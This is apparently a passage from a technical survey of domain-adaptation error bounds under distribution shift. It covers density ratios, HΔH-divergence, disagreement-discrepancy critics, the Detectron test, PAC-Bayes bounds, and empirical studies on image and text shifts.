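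The trace can stay almost the same even when the domains are easy to tell apart. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features instead of one, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, and the target mean is shifted by a total distance of 10. The domain classifier is as accurate as before, but the trace rises only from 1,000 to 1,100, so the shift adds about 10% to the excess error.

Re-weighting hurts in such cases because it discards information. For a line through the origin, with source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.9, 1], ordinary training gives an excess error on the target of about 2.7σ²/n. Weighting by the density ratio keeps only the examples above 0.9, about a tenth of the total, and raises the excess error to 10σ²/n.

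### When the form is slightly wrong

The line's good result depends on the relation being exactly linear. Suppose instead that y = wx + 0.05(x² − 1) plus noise, and the learner still fits a line through the origin. On the source, the extra term is uncorrelated with x, so the best slope is still w. The misfit is the average square of the extra term.

| | Average of (x² − 1)² | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
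| Source, mean 0 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Target, mean 10 | 10,402 | about 26 |

The misfit is 5,200 times as large on the target as on the source. More source data would not reduce the target misfit, because the line is already the best fit to the source. A line fitted to target data would have a misfit of about 0.25, so H contains a much better model for the target.

Measuring source error would not reveal the problem. With σ² = 1, the misfit raises the source error from 1 to 1.005, while an estimate of that error from 10,000 fresh examples has a standard error of about 0.014. A test for curvature on the same examples would easily detect the misfit, since the coefficient of 0.05 is about seven standard errors from zero, but the analyst would have to think to test for that term.

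Ge and colleagues prove that when the model class is misspecified, ordinary training can settle on the wrong model even with unlimited data, while weighted training finds the right one. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio. The ratio here is unbounded, and there are no source examples near 10 to weight. In its deliberately misspecified regressions, *TILT* (2026) fits a cubic polynomial to a cubic curve with an added local ripple. Its graph of target error omits the model trained on unweighted source data to keep the scale readable.

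Ge and colleagues argue that their well-specified setting is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to come close to any true relation. The line with a source misfit of 0.005 also comes close to the truth, judged by source data alone, but being approximately right on the source does not limit the error elsewhere. Their theorem also requires source data to determine the parameters uniquely, an assumption they say future work should remove. A network with more weights than training examples usually does not meet this requirement, because many settings of the weights fit the source equally well and may differ on the target.

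*Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a related result for polynomials. If the model and the true function are both low-degree polynomials, a small source error limits the target error under mild conditions, even when the two domains have no inputs in common. For two normal distributions, the factor between the errors grows as a power of the distance between their means, whereas the factor from the density ratio grows exponentially. The power increases with the degree, so higher-degree polynomials extrapolate less reliably.

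One experiment compared a polynomial of degree 20 with a six-layer neural network on a function made of sine waves. Both were trained on inputs from a small rectangle. On a much larger square around it, the polynomial followed the true function over a considerable area, while the network failed completely. The experiment covers only one function and one network, but it shows that fitting the source data well is not enough for extrapolation.

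### The change may lie in features that the model ignores

A spam filter that reads only the words of a message has the same error this year as last year if the mix of words and labels has not changed. But the dates of the two years' messages do not overlap, so if the class also includes filters that read the date, half the divergence is 1. The bound is then at least 1, which rules out no error rate.

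If a model uses only some features z of each input, its error depends only on how often each combination of z and label occurs. The density-ratio bound can therefore use the ratio for z instead of the ratio for the whole input, provided that the labels depend on z in the same way in both domains. The ratio for z is an average of the ratios for the inputs that share the same z, so its maximum is never higher than the maximum for whole inputs. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* points out that if z has the same distribution in both domains, the largest ratio is 1 and the excess errors in the two domains are equal.

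Hanneke and Kpotufe give a geometric example. The source and target inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes around the same centre, and the models are flat boundaries through that centre. Such a model classifies an input only by its direction from the centre, so its error is the same on both spheres even though they share no inputs. The density ratio is infinite, but the HΔH-divergence is 0 because no model in this class uses distance. The divergence would be large for a class that also contained models that use distance.

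Ignoring irrelevant features also improves re-weighting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that weights vary less when they are based on a representation that keeps everything relevant to the label than when they are based on the whole input. Under the paper's assumptions, the representation-based weights also give a lower expected target error once the sample is large enough.

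It is hard to tell whether training has produced a model that ignores the right features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse what data a learner needs to find this out. They assume that at least one available set of features predicts the label as well as possible and places every target input close to some source input, with nearby source and target inputs sharing the same label. They illustrate three cases with invented photographs of cows and camels, which the learner can classify by the animal's shape or by the background.

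| Source photographs | Target photographs | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals on grass and on sand | Both animals on snow | Source data alone |
| Cows on grass, camels on sand | Both animals on snow | Unlabelled target data as well |
| Cows on grass, camels on sand | Cows on sand, camels on grass | Some labelled target data |

In the first row, the background does not predict the animal even in the source, so the learner can discard it. In the second row, shape and background work equally well on the source, but the unlabelled photographs show that the target backgrounds are new while the shapes are familiar. In the third row, both the shapes and the backgrounds look familiar. A classifier based on shape would always be right and one based on background would always be wrong, so a single labelled target photograph would show which one to use. Johansson and colleagues'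 example with two features of opposite sign belongs to this third case.

The density ratio is infinite in all three cases for a learner that uses whole photographs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that source data alone are enough if every set of features that works on the source also has the other two properties. If some set works on the source but lacks them, any learner that succeeds on the given problem fails on another with an almost identical source. On that second problem, its error exceeds the minimum by more than 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 1/4, however large the samples are. When target labels are necessary, the number required depends mainly on the complexity of the available sets of features and grows only logarithmically with the amount of source data.

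A feature that never varies in the source is especially dangerous, because training can't reveal its effect. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example with features that are either −1 or 1. If the first feature is always −1 in the source, a model whose error is x₁ + 1 has no error on any source input. On a target where the feature takes both values equally often, the model is off by 2 on half the inputs. The date in the spam example is harmless only if the filter ignores it.

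### Small λ and shared labels are not enough

All these reasons rely on something besides the divergence, such as a bounded density ratio or a correct model form. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a good joint model and a shared labelling rule are not sufficient on their own.

The proof combines problems A and B. In problem B, inputs above 0.95 have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, which violates covariate shift. To avoid this, the proof fills that interval with alternating source and target points, as in the earlier example of a small divergence with a large λ. The domains now share no inputs, so a single labelling rule can give the source points label 1 and the target points either label. λ is still 0.10 if the target labels are 1 and 0.05 if they are 0. Shortening the interval brings both values as close to 0 as one likes, while half the divergence approaches 1.

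The learner receives the same data in both cases, so the argument from the earlier example applies. For any learner and any sample size, one of the two labellings gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem covers thresholds and many larger classes, including linear classifiers.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a small divergence is necessary. It is necessary for a guarantee that must hold under every labelling consistent with the data, but a particular model can succeed without it. When the target labels are all 0, a model trained in the ordinary way on source data classifies every target input correctly, even though half the divergence is 0.95. The bound gives no guarantee at a divergence that large, but the divergence alone is no reason to expect a target error closer to 1 than to 0.

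## Bounds for one trained model, from disagreement on unlabelled data

Someone who has already trained a model wants to bound only that model's error, but the HΔH-divergence depends on the worst pair of models in the class. Later bounds hold the trained model fixed, so the search is only for a second model that agrees with it on the source data and disagrees with it on the target data.

### Fixing one of the two models

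Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, defined the disparity discrepancy of a trained model h:

d_h(S, T) = max [ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)] over all h′ in H

Only h′ varies here. The difference also keeps its sign, so a second model counts only if it disagrees with h more often on the target than on the source. The proof of the three-term bound still works, because it compares h with nothing except the best joint model, which is one of the candidates for h′:

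ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d_h(S, T) + λ

The disparity discrepancy never exceeds half the HΔH-divergence, so this bound is at least as tight as the original. In the earlier example, source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], target inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1], the correct threshold is 0.95 and the trained one is 0.955. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.9, but the disparity discrepancy is smaller because it compares other thresholds only with the trained one. The largest gap comes from a threshold of 0.9, which disagrees with the trained one on 55% of target inputs and 5.5% of source inputs. The disparity discrepancy is therefore 0.495, which lowers the bound on target error from 90.5% to 50%, compared with a true target error of 5%.

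In the worked example with a target uniform on [0.5, 1.5], restricting the bound to the trained model does not tighten it. A threshold at 1.5 disagrees with the trained threshold of 0.65 on 85% of target inputs and 35% of source inputs. The difference of 0.5 equals half the divergence, so the bound stays at 55%.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the measure mainly for training. They train a second classifier to raise the discrepancy while the network adjusts its representation to lower it. On Office-Home, the resulting networks classified an average of 68.1% of target images correctly, compared with 57.6% for DANN. But when they trained the second classifier alone, without adjusting the representation, the discrepancy between camera photographs and Amazon product pictures soon reached its maximum of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep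 Learning*, warn that the HΔH-divergence and the disparity discrepancy both become meaningless when the class of models is too large, as it often is with deep networks. A useful bound therefore also needs a smaller class for the second classifier.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, supplied one. They call the second model a critic, and define the disagreement discrepancy of a model h and a critic h′ as

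Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

The disparity discrepancy is the largest value of this quantity over all critics. Rosenfeld and Garg first put the true labelling function y* in the critic's place, which gives an identity:

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*)

The identity is exact but trivial, since Δ(h, y*) is just the rise in error from source to target, and nobody can measure that without target labels. They then assume that a critic from a limited class H can do at least as much damage as the truth:

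Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), where h′ is the critic found by training

Their reason is that nobody chose the true labels to make h fail, whereas the critic is trained to do exactly that. If the class H contains the true labelling function, the best critic in H satisfies the assumption automatically. The assumption can also hold when H doesn't contain it, because some simpler critic may still have a larger discrepancy than the true function.

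Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics on top of the network's representation. They cite earlier experiments in which retraining only a network's last layer gave high accuracy after a shift. They argue that if simple functions of the features can label the target well, then the labelling rules worth worrying about are simple ones that fit the source.

### Training the critic and computing the bound

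The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, and use either its features or its logits (the scores it gives to each class) as the critic's inputs.
2. Train a linear critic to give the same answer as the network on source inputs and any other answer on target inputs.
3. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
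4. On held-out data, measure the network's source error and its disagreement with the critic in each domain.

Training the critic requires a smooth loss, because a count of disagreements gives no gradient. On source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with the network's answers as labels. On target inputs they use log₂(1 + exp(s − s̄)), where s is the critic's score for the network's answer and s̄ is the average of its scores for the other classes. This loss is small when s is well below s̄. It is convex in the scores and never smaller than the 0-or-1 count of agreements it replaces. One earlier method reversed the sign of the cross-entropy loss, which gave much smaller discrepancies in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests.

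Their main result, Theorem 3.6, says that if the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

The hats mark values measured on samples of n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities differs from its expected value. Each source input can raise the sum by 1/n_S, if the network and the critic make the same mistake, or lower it by 1/n_S, if only the critic is wrong. Each target input adds either 0 or 1/n_T. The ranges are therefore 2/n_S and 1/n_T, and the factor of 4 comes from squaring the 2 in the source range.

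With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 inputs from each domain, the term is √(50,000 × 4.605 / 200,000,000), or about 0.03. Suppose a network misclassifies 8% of source inputs, and the best critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The bound is then 0.08 + (0.30 − 0.05) + 0.03, or about 36%.

With samples of the same size, the allowance for the HΔH-divergence was 0.19 even for thresholds. Theorem 3.6 contains no VC dimension because it concerns one network and one critic, both fixed before the measurement. Finding the best critic is still difficult, but that difficulty is now part of the assumption, which requires the critic found by training to match the truth.

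The bound's sample-size term is still large when there are few target inputs. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested have only 68. With 10,000 source inputs, the term is about 0.19 for those shifts, and unlimited source data would only reduce it to 0.18.

### Why the bound can be informative when the domains are easy to separate

Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the advantage over divergence bounds with a drawing of squares and circles that a straight line must separate. Four points at the corners of a square are enough to reproduce it. The two left corners are source points, labelled "square" at the top and "circle" at the bottom. The two right corners are target points with unknown labels.

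A vertical line separates the domains perfectly, so the H-divergence is at its maximum. So is the HΔH-divergence, because this line and one that leaves all four corners on the same side disagree on every target point and no source point. Every divergence bound is therefore vacuous, whatever model training produces. The critic's bound depends on the model:

| | Horizontal line through the middle | Slanted line that cuts off the top left corner |
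|---|---|---|
| Answers on the target | square at the top, circle at the bottom | circle for both |
| Source error | 0 | 0 |
| Half the HΔH-divergence | 1 | 1 |
| Largest discrepancy of a linear critic | 0.5 | 1 |
| Critic's bound on target error, without the sample term | 0.5 | 1 |

A critic that contradicts the horizontal line on both target points and agrees with it on both source points would have to answer "square" at two diagonally opposite corners and "circle" at the other two. No straight line does that, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 0.5. The slanted line is easier to contradict, because a critic that cuts off only the bottom left corner agrees with it on both source points and answers "square" for both target points.

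The true labels could still follow the diagonals, in which case the horizontal line would be wrong on the whole target and its bound of 0.5 would be false. Rosenfeld and Garg accept this possibility but consider it unlikely with real data.

The method can also be too pessimistic. In the worked example, the critic at 1.5 disagrees with the trained threshold on 35% of source inputs, although labelled source data show that the threshold is wrong on only 5%. That critic cannot match the true labels, but it still sets the bound because the discrepancy subtracts source disagreement without limiting it. Wang and Mao's limit on source error would rule out this critic.

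### The 2023 experiments

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite pictures, tumour slides from different hospitals, and objects in different artistic styles. They compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence. One of these, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of source inputs with confidence below it equals the source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold.

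The table gives the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, and the coverage, which is the share of cases where the true error was no higher than predicted. The critic's bounds use δ = 0.01.

| Method | Mean error, other training | Coverage, other training | Mean error, domain-adversarial training | Coverage, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.084 | 0.183 |
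| Critic on features | 0.281 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 0.989 | 0.094 | 0.750 |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 0.083 | 0.756 | 0.064 | 0.417 |

Without domain-adversarial training, the bound on logits held in 98.9% of cases, and the one or so failures missed by about 0.1 percentage points. On average, the bound was 15 points away from the true accuracy, more than twice as far as thresholded confidence. But thresholded confidence stayed at or below the true accuracy in only 30% of cases, whereas an estimate that erred equally often in both directions would do so in about 50%. When thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy, it did so by 8.4 points on average. These overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, so thresholded confidence was least reliable on the worst shifts.

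A fairer comparison gives the confidence methods a safety margin too. Rosenfeld and Garg added a constant to each method's error estimates, choosing it on all the datasets but one and testing it on the dataset left out. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, thresholded confidence reached 94.4%, with a mean error of 0.150, the same as the critic's bound. Much of the bound's apparent advantage in coverage therefore comes from its more cautious estimates. The remaining difference is in the size of the failures. When adjusted thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy, it still did so by almost 9 points on average.

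The bound also depends on whether the critic takes features or logits as input. A critic with fewer inputs has fewer ways to disagree, which lowers the bound. With logits, the bound held in nearly all cases, but it failed for many shifts when Rosenfeld and Garg kept only a small fraction of the main directions of variation in the features. They noticed that critics with too few inputs were slow to learn to agree with the model on source data, and based a score on this that needs no target labels. The score roughly tracked how tight the bound was, though they call it far from perfect.

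Coverage on logits fell to 75% for networks trained with DANN or a related method. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted a drop, because any critic can serve as a domain classifier. Guessing "target" wherever the critic and the network disagree, and "source" elsewhere, gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. Domain-adversarial training changes the representation so that such classifiers fail. If none exceeds 60% on the new representation, no critic's discrepancy can exceed 0.2, even if the network's error rises by much more from source to target. In the extreme case, Zhao and colleagues' example with shifted intervals, every critic has a discrepancy of 0 after alignment, so the bound for a model with no source error is 0, although its target error is 1.

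### Inputs that occur in both domains

When the domains overlap, the critic may be trained to agree with the filter on a newsletter in the source mail and to disagree with it on the same newsletter in the target mail. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes training unstable and critics needlessly pessimistic. A model that does well on newsletters in the source should also do well on them in the target, provided the labels are the same.

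Overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy discounts disagreement on target inputs that resemble source inputs. It trains a domain classifier and multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by the probability that the classifier gives to "target". An input with a probability of 0.3 therefore gets 30% of the weight of an input with a probability of 1. Source inputs keep their full weight, so the critic still has to agree with the model on them.

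On 4,000 artificial datasets, the original critics disagreed with the model more often on source data as the overlap grew, while the new critics did not. Mishra and Liu then repeated most of the 2023 image experiments and added a dataset of online comments. On logits, without domain-adversarial training, the mean error fell from 0.153 to 0.119 and coverage fell from 0.989 to 0.934. With domain-adversarial training, the mean error fell from 0.088 to 0.074 and coverage from 0.750 to 0.733.

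The new bound therefore gives a better estimate but is less reliable as a guarantee. At δ = 0.01, it should fail in about 1% of cases, but it failed in 6.6%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. Most failures were small, and the average failure overestimated accuracy by 2.9 points.

The theory behind the method also assumes more than the argument for it supports. It requires that mistakes on overlapping inputs make up no more of the target than of the source, but overlapping inputs may be much more common in the target. In the earlier example with a target uniform on [0.9, 1], the whole target lies in the overlap, so the theoretical bound is at most the source error of 0.5%, while the target error is 5%. The practical weights would largely avoid this failure, because a good domain classifier would give these inputs a 10/11 probability of belonging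 to the target.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A hospital with data on 20 new patients cannot get a tight error bound, but it may still want to know whether to trust its model. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents the Detectron, a statistical test of whether models that fit the source data can disagree on the new data. If they can, the source data do not determine the right answers for the new data.

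The test trains a critic of the same kind as the deployed model, with the same algorithm. The critic must fit the labelled training data, and disagrees with the deployed model on the new inputs only where this doesn't hurt the fit. With 20 new patients, each disagreement has a weight of 1/21, so disagreeing on all 20 counts for less than one correct prediction on the training data. Further critics, up to five in total, concentrate on the patients for whom the earlier critics agreed with the model. The result is the share of patients for whom at least one critic disagrees with the model.

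A flexible critic can produce some disagreement by memorising individual inputs, even when the distribution has not shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore run the same procedure 100 times on held-out source samples of the same size. The test reports a shift if disagreement on the new data exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs, which limits the false alarm rate to about 5%. A second version compares how widely the critics' combined predictions spread over the classes.

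Ginsberg and colleagues also prove a theorem for critics tested on unseen data. If the domains are identical and a critic is tested on n new inputs from each, the probability that it disagrees more often on the target is at most ½(1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ), where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this bound is about 41%, so a higher probability implies a shift. But holding back part of a very small sample leaves too little data, so the practical test trains and measures its critics on the same target inputs. It therefore relies on the comparison with source samples instead of the theorem.

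The experiments used three shifts that lower performance. The first replaces the CIFAR-10 photographs with a newer set collected in a similar way, which lowers accuracy from 87% to 77%. The second moves a tumour detector to another hospital, and the third moves a heart disease model to patients from other places. The table shows how often the spread-based version raised an alarm, compared with a test that trains a domain classifier on half the sample and checks it on the other half.

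| Shift | Target inputs | Detectron | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 10 | 35% | 3% |
| New photographs | 50 | 92% | 4% |
| New hospital | 10 | 97% | 11% |
| New hospital | 50 | 100% | 59% |
| New heart patients | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| New heart patients | 50 | 100% | 98% |

These results show that the test detects harmful shifts from very few inputs, but not whether it ignores harmless ones, because all three shifts were harmful and the false alarm rate is for data with no shift.

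Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift "harmful" if some models with low source error disagree more often on the target than on the source. By this definition, the shift in the invented mailbox is harmful even for a user of filter h′, which makes no mistakes, because filters h and h′ disagree only on target mail. An alarm therefore means that the source data don't determine the correct labels on the target, though the deployed model may still predict them correctly.

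### Whether training finds the strongest critic

Both the bound and the test can be falsely reassuring if training fails to find the strongest critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues can fail to find it, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. This can happen when there are more than two classes and the domains overlap.

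Suppose there are ten classes, and an input occurs 1.25 times as often in the target as in the source. Contradicting the model there gains more on the target than it loses on the source, so the strongest critic disagrees. With equal weight on both domains, each loss reaches its minimum at different probabilities:

| Loss | Critic's probability for the model's answer | Probability for the other nine classes | Critic's answer |
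|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsberg and colleagues | 44% | 6% each | agrees |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 18% | 9% each | agrees |
| Marchant and colleagues | 44% | 56% in total, divided in any way | either |

The older losses spread the remaining probability evenly, so the model's answer still has the highest probability. With ten classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss makes this mistake at density ratios between 1 and 1.8, and Ginsberg and colleagues' loss makes it at ratios between 1 and 9.

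Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the model's answer. They present a proof that this loss is consistent, meaning that any critic that minimises it also maximises the true discrepancy. This is correct for two classes, where the three losses are equivalent, but the last row of the table is a counterexample for three or more. There the critic gives the model's answer 44%, and the loss is at its minimum however the remaining 56% is divided among the other classes. The critic disagrees with the model, as it should, if one class gets the whole 56%, but agrees if it is spread evenly over nine. The appendix notes that the division is arbitrary but still concludes that the critic must disagree. Minimising the new loss can therefore produce the strongest critic, which the older losses rule out in such cases, but does not guarantee it.

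The new loss still did better in practice. Across 130 combinations of shift and trained network, it found a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of cases. In another experiment, Marchant and colleagues altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. The new loss beat both older ones in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were. It also separated shifted from unshifted samples better when used in the Detectron, with heart disease graded in five levels. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20.

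Marchant and colleagues use stronger critics, which raise the error bound, making it looser but less likely to fail. Mishra and Liu instead accept weaker critics to bring the bound closer to the true error. Even with the stronger critics, the bound failed more often than it should at small values of δ, under both the new loss and Rosenfeld and Garg's. The 130 combinations include networks with domain-adversarial training, which may partly explain the excess failures.

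### What the bounds assume about the true labels

Even if the search found the worst critic, the bound would still assume that the true labels have no larger a discrepancy with the model than that critic does. This assumption can fail in ways that unlabelled data cannot reveal, as it does for the interleaved points from the impossibility theorem when the target labels are all 1. No threshold has a discrepancy of more than 1/6 with the model that labels everything 0, so Rosenfeld and Garg's bound for that model is 1/6, ignoring the sample term, but its true error on the target is 1.

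Mishra and Liu also give a version of the bound that adds λ, which makes it correct for these points. They then set λ to zero, arguing that both domains share one labelling function. But a shared labelling function doesn't guarantee that λ is zero, since the interleaved points also have one and their λ is 5/6.

The bound can also fail when labels change. In the invented mailbox, the critic's bound for filter h stays at 40% when the new user considers newsletters spam, although the filter's error is then 70%. The Detectron would also fail to detect this change.

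Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The theorem therefore restates the limit on target error as a claim about critics, which may be easier to judge, rather than deriving it from a weaker condition. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this an advantage over confidence-based estimates, whose conditions are harder to interpret, and it allowed them to predict the trouble with domain-adversarial training.

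The equivalence also lets us check the assumption once enough target data has been labelled. If the measured target error is far enough below the critic's bound, the check confirms the assumption, because chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this check to shifts with at least 500 target inputs, excluding domain-adversarial networks and allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error. It confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits, and was inconclusive for the rest. These results don't establish that the assumption holds for a new shift without labels.

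## Whether measured divergence tracks error in experiments

A divergence can be tested on real data in two ways. One is to compute the whole bound and check whether it is low enough to rule out any error rates. The other is to measure the divergence for many shifts and check whether models lose more accuracy when it is larger. A divergence can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a bound that was always exactly 60 percentage points above the true error would rank every shift correctly but would be a poor guarantee.

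Experiments of both kinds from 2010 to 2023 used linear classifiers and networks that are small by current standards. They provide evidence about the divergence measures, but little about how much accuracy a current language model would lose on unfamiliar data.

### The product reviews of 2010

Ben-David and colleagues also compared distance with error in experiments that combined clothing reviews with reviews of one of four other kinds of product. They counted one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and discarded the rest.

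Models trained on more distant sources made more errors on clothing reviews. This agrees with the theory, but four sources and one target are very little data. Even if distance were unrelated to error, ranking four sources by distance and by error would give the same order one time in 24.

The bound's numerical value was useless, even with λ left out. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 1/2, which is the error rate of random guessing on such reviews.

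### What the bounds come to for neural networks

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviews 25 papers with domain adaptation bounds. None had computed the full value of its own bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels.

Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two tasks they had designed to favour the theory. In both tasks, source and target share a labelling rule, every target input can also occur in the source, and the density ratio is known and never exceeds about 11. In the first task, a classifier predicts whether a digit is below 5. The images are a mix of plain handwritten digits and digits blended into photographs, in different proportions for source and target. In the second, a classifier predicts whether a chest X-ray shows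 no disease. The source is one hospital dataset plus 20% of another, and the target is the remaining 80%.

All four bounds use PAC-Bayes analysis, which covers a random choice of network instead of a single network. Adding random noise to the trained weights gives a distribution over networks, called the posterior. The analysis compares it with another distribution, the prior, which must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. The sampling term then grows with the KL divergence between posterior and prior, and the VC dimension drops out. For the version that weights source examples by their density ratio, the bound is

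average target error ≤ (weighted source error) / γ + B · (KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m)

Here B is the largest density ratio, m is the number of labelled source examples, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. As an invented example, suppose KL is 2,000, m is 40,000, δ is 0.05 and γ is 1/2. Without a shift, B is 1 and the last term is 0.10. If B is 11, the last term is 1.10, so the bound is vacuous even for networks that make no mistakes. Breitholtz and Johansson found that much of the looseness came from multiplying sampling error by shift in this way.

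With a prior that ignored the data, all four bounds exceeded 100% on both tasks. Breitholtz and Johansson then centred the prior on a network trained for one pass over part of the source data. They trained this network further on all the source data to get the posterior, and evaluated the bounds on the part not used for the prior. This kept the KL divergence between posterior and prior small early in training. The bounds fell substantially, some to below 100%.

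| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | Result with a trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Change in how often two random networks disagree, plus a term that needs target labels | Lowest overall; the term that needs labels can make up much of it |
| Importance weighting | Density ratio of each source example | Close behind the additive bound |
| Multiplicative | Largest density ratio, applied to all source examples alike | Generally higher, because the factor of 11 multiplies both source mistakes and the KL term |
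| MMD | Distance between the two sets of images | Mostly the distance between the images at first, which training cannot reduce |

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the most that any function in a certain class of smooth functions can differ between its average on the source data and its average on the target data.

The additive bound's low value is less impressive than it looks. With two possible labels, the average error of a random network equals half the rate at which two random networks disagree, plus the rate at which both are wrong. The rise in error from source to target therefore equals half the change in disagreement plus the change in the rate of shared mistakes. The bound adds the absolute values of these two terms to the source error. Measuring shared mistakes on the target requires target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for their analysis.

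The importance weighting bound was the tightest that could be computed in practice, without target labels, but it contains no divergence. It was informative because the density ratios were known exactly and the labelling rule was shared, and neither is true of most real shifts. Photographed house numbers and handwritten digits, a standard pair in adaptation research, hardly overlap as images.

Neither bound worked well for deciding when to stop training. The KL term grows as the weights move away from the prior, so the bounds were usually lowest at a different point in training than when the network did best on the target.

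For *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022) trained more than 12,000 models on images and text, and used target labels to study λ. They trained models on source and target data together and added the two error rates. The sum was usually close to 0 on the training samples, but the upper limits on λ from held-out data, which allowed for sampling error, varied widely and many were large.

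Sicilia and colleagues take the first result as a sign that λ is often small. But a flexible network can memorise both samples, so a sum near 0 does not show that one rule works on new data from both domains. The high limits on held-out data do not show that λ is large either, because each limit includes the sampling allowance.

### Predicting the loss of accuracy on new text

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, tested far more shifts than the 2010 experiment. For sentiment, they used reviews of 21 kinds of Amazon product, plus Yelp reviews and film reviews, giving 506 source-target pairs. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they used 56 pairs.

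Their method needs labelled data from several other domains. For each trained model, they measured the distance to each of these domains and the drop in accuracy there, and fitted a straight line relating the two. They then measured the distance to a new domain, which doesn't require labels, and used the line to predict the drop in accuracy. The table gives the average error of these predictions in percentage points.

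| Basis of the prediction | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the other domains | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| Domain classifier on the text | 2.51 | 1.24 |
| Domain classifier on the model's representation | 2.15 | 0.89 |
| Fall in the model's confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 |
| Fall in confidence after calibration | 2.67 | 1.12 |

The domain classifiers cut the prediction error by more than half for sentiment. For tagging, the classifier on the text did worse than assuming the average loss, but that assumption was off by only about one point, so there was little left to predict.

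In the same sentiment data, the text-based distances were useful for predicting the drop in accuracy, but the three-term bound would have been much larger than that drop. The distances ran from roughly 0.65 to 1 on a scale that corresponds to half the divergence, so the bound would have been above 65% for practically every shift, while accuracy fell by about 30 points at most.

The line also differed between source domains, so a distance of 0.8 could mean a small loss for one model and a large loss for another. Elsahar and Gallé found that the prediction error became acceptable with three labelled domains and kept falling as they added more.

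They then put a tag naming the domain at the start of every review. The tag is unrelated to whether a review is positive, but it lets a domain classifier separate any two domains perfectly, like the dates in the spam filter example. Every pair now had the maximum distance, and a line fitted to identical distances can only predict the average loss. Its prediction error was therefore 4.35 points, the same as for the average. Measuring distance on the model's representation did not help (4.6 points), because shallow networks kept the tag in it. Deeper networks were less affected. Predictions from calibrated confidence were still off by only 2.81 points.

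### Different measures do best on different tasks

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (*Domain Divergences*, 2020) compared 12 measures of divergence on 130 shifts in three language tasks: tagging, sentiment, and finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Using DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the loss of performance. They did not fit a line to predict new losses.

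| Measure | Tagging | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence between word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
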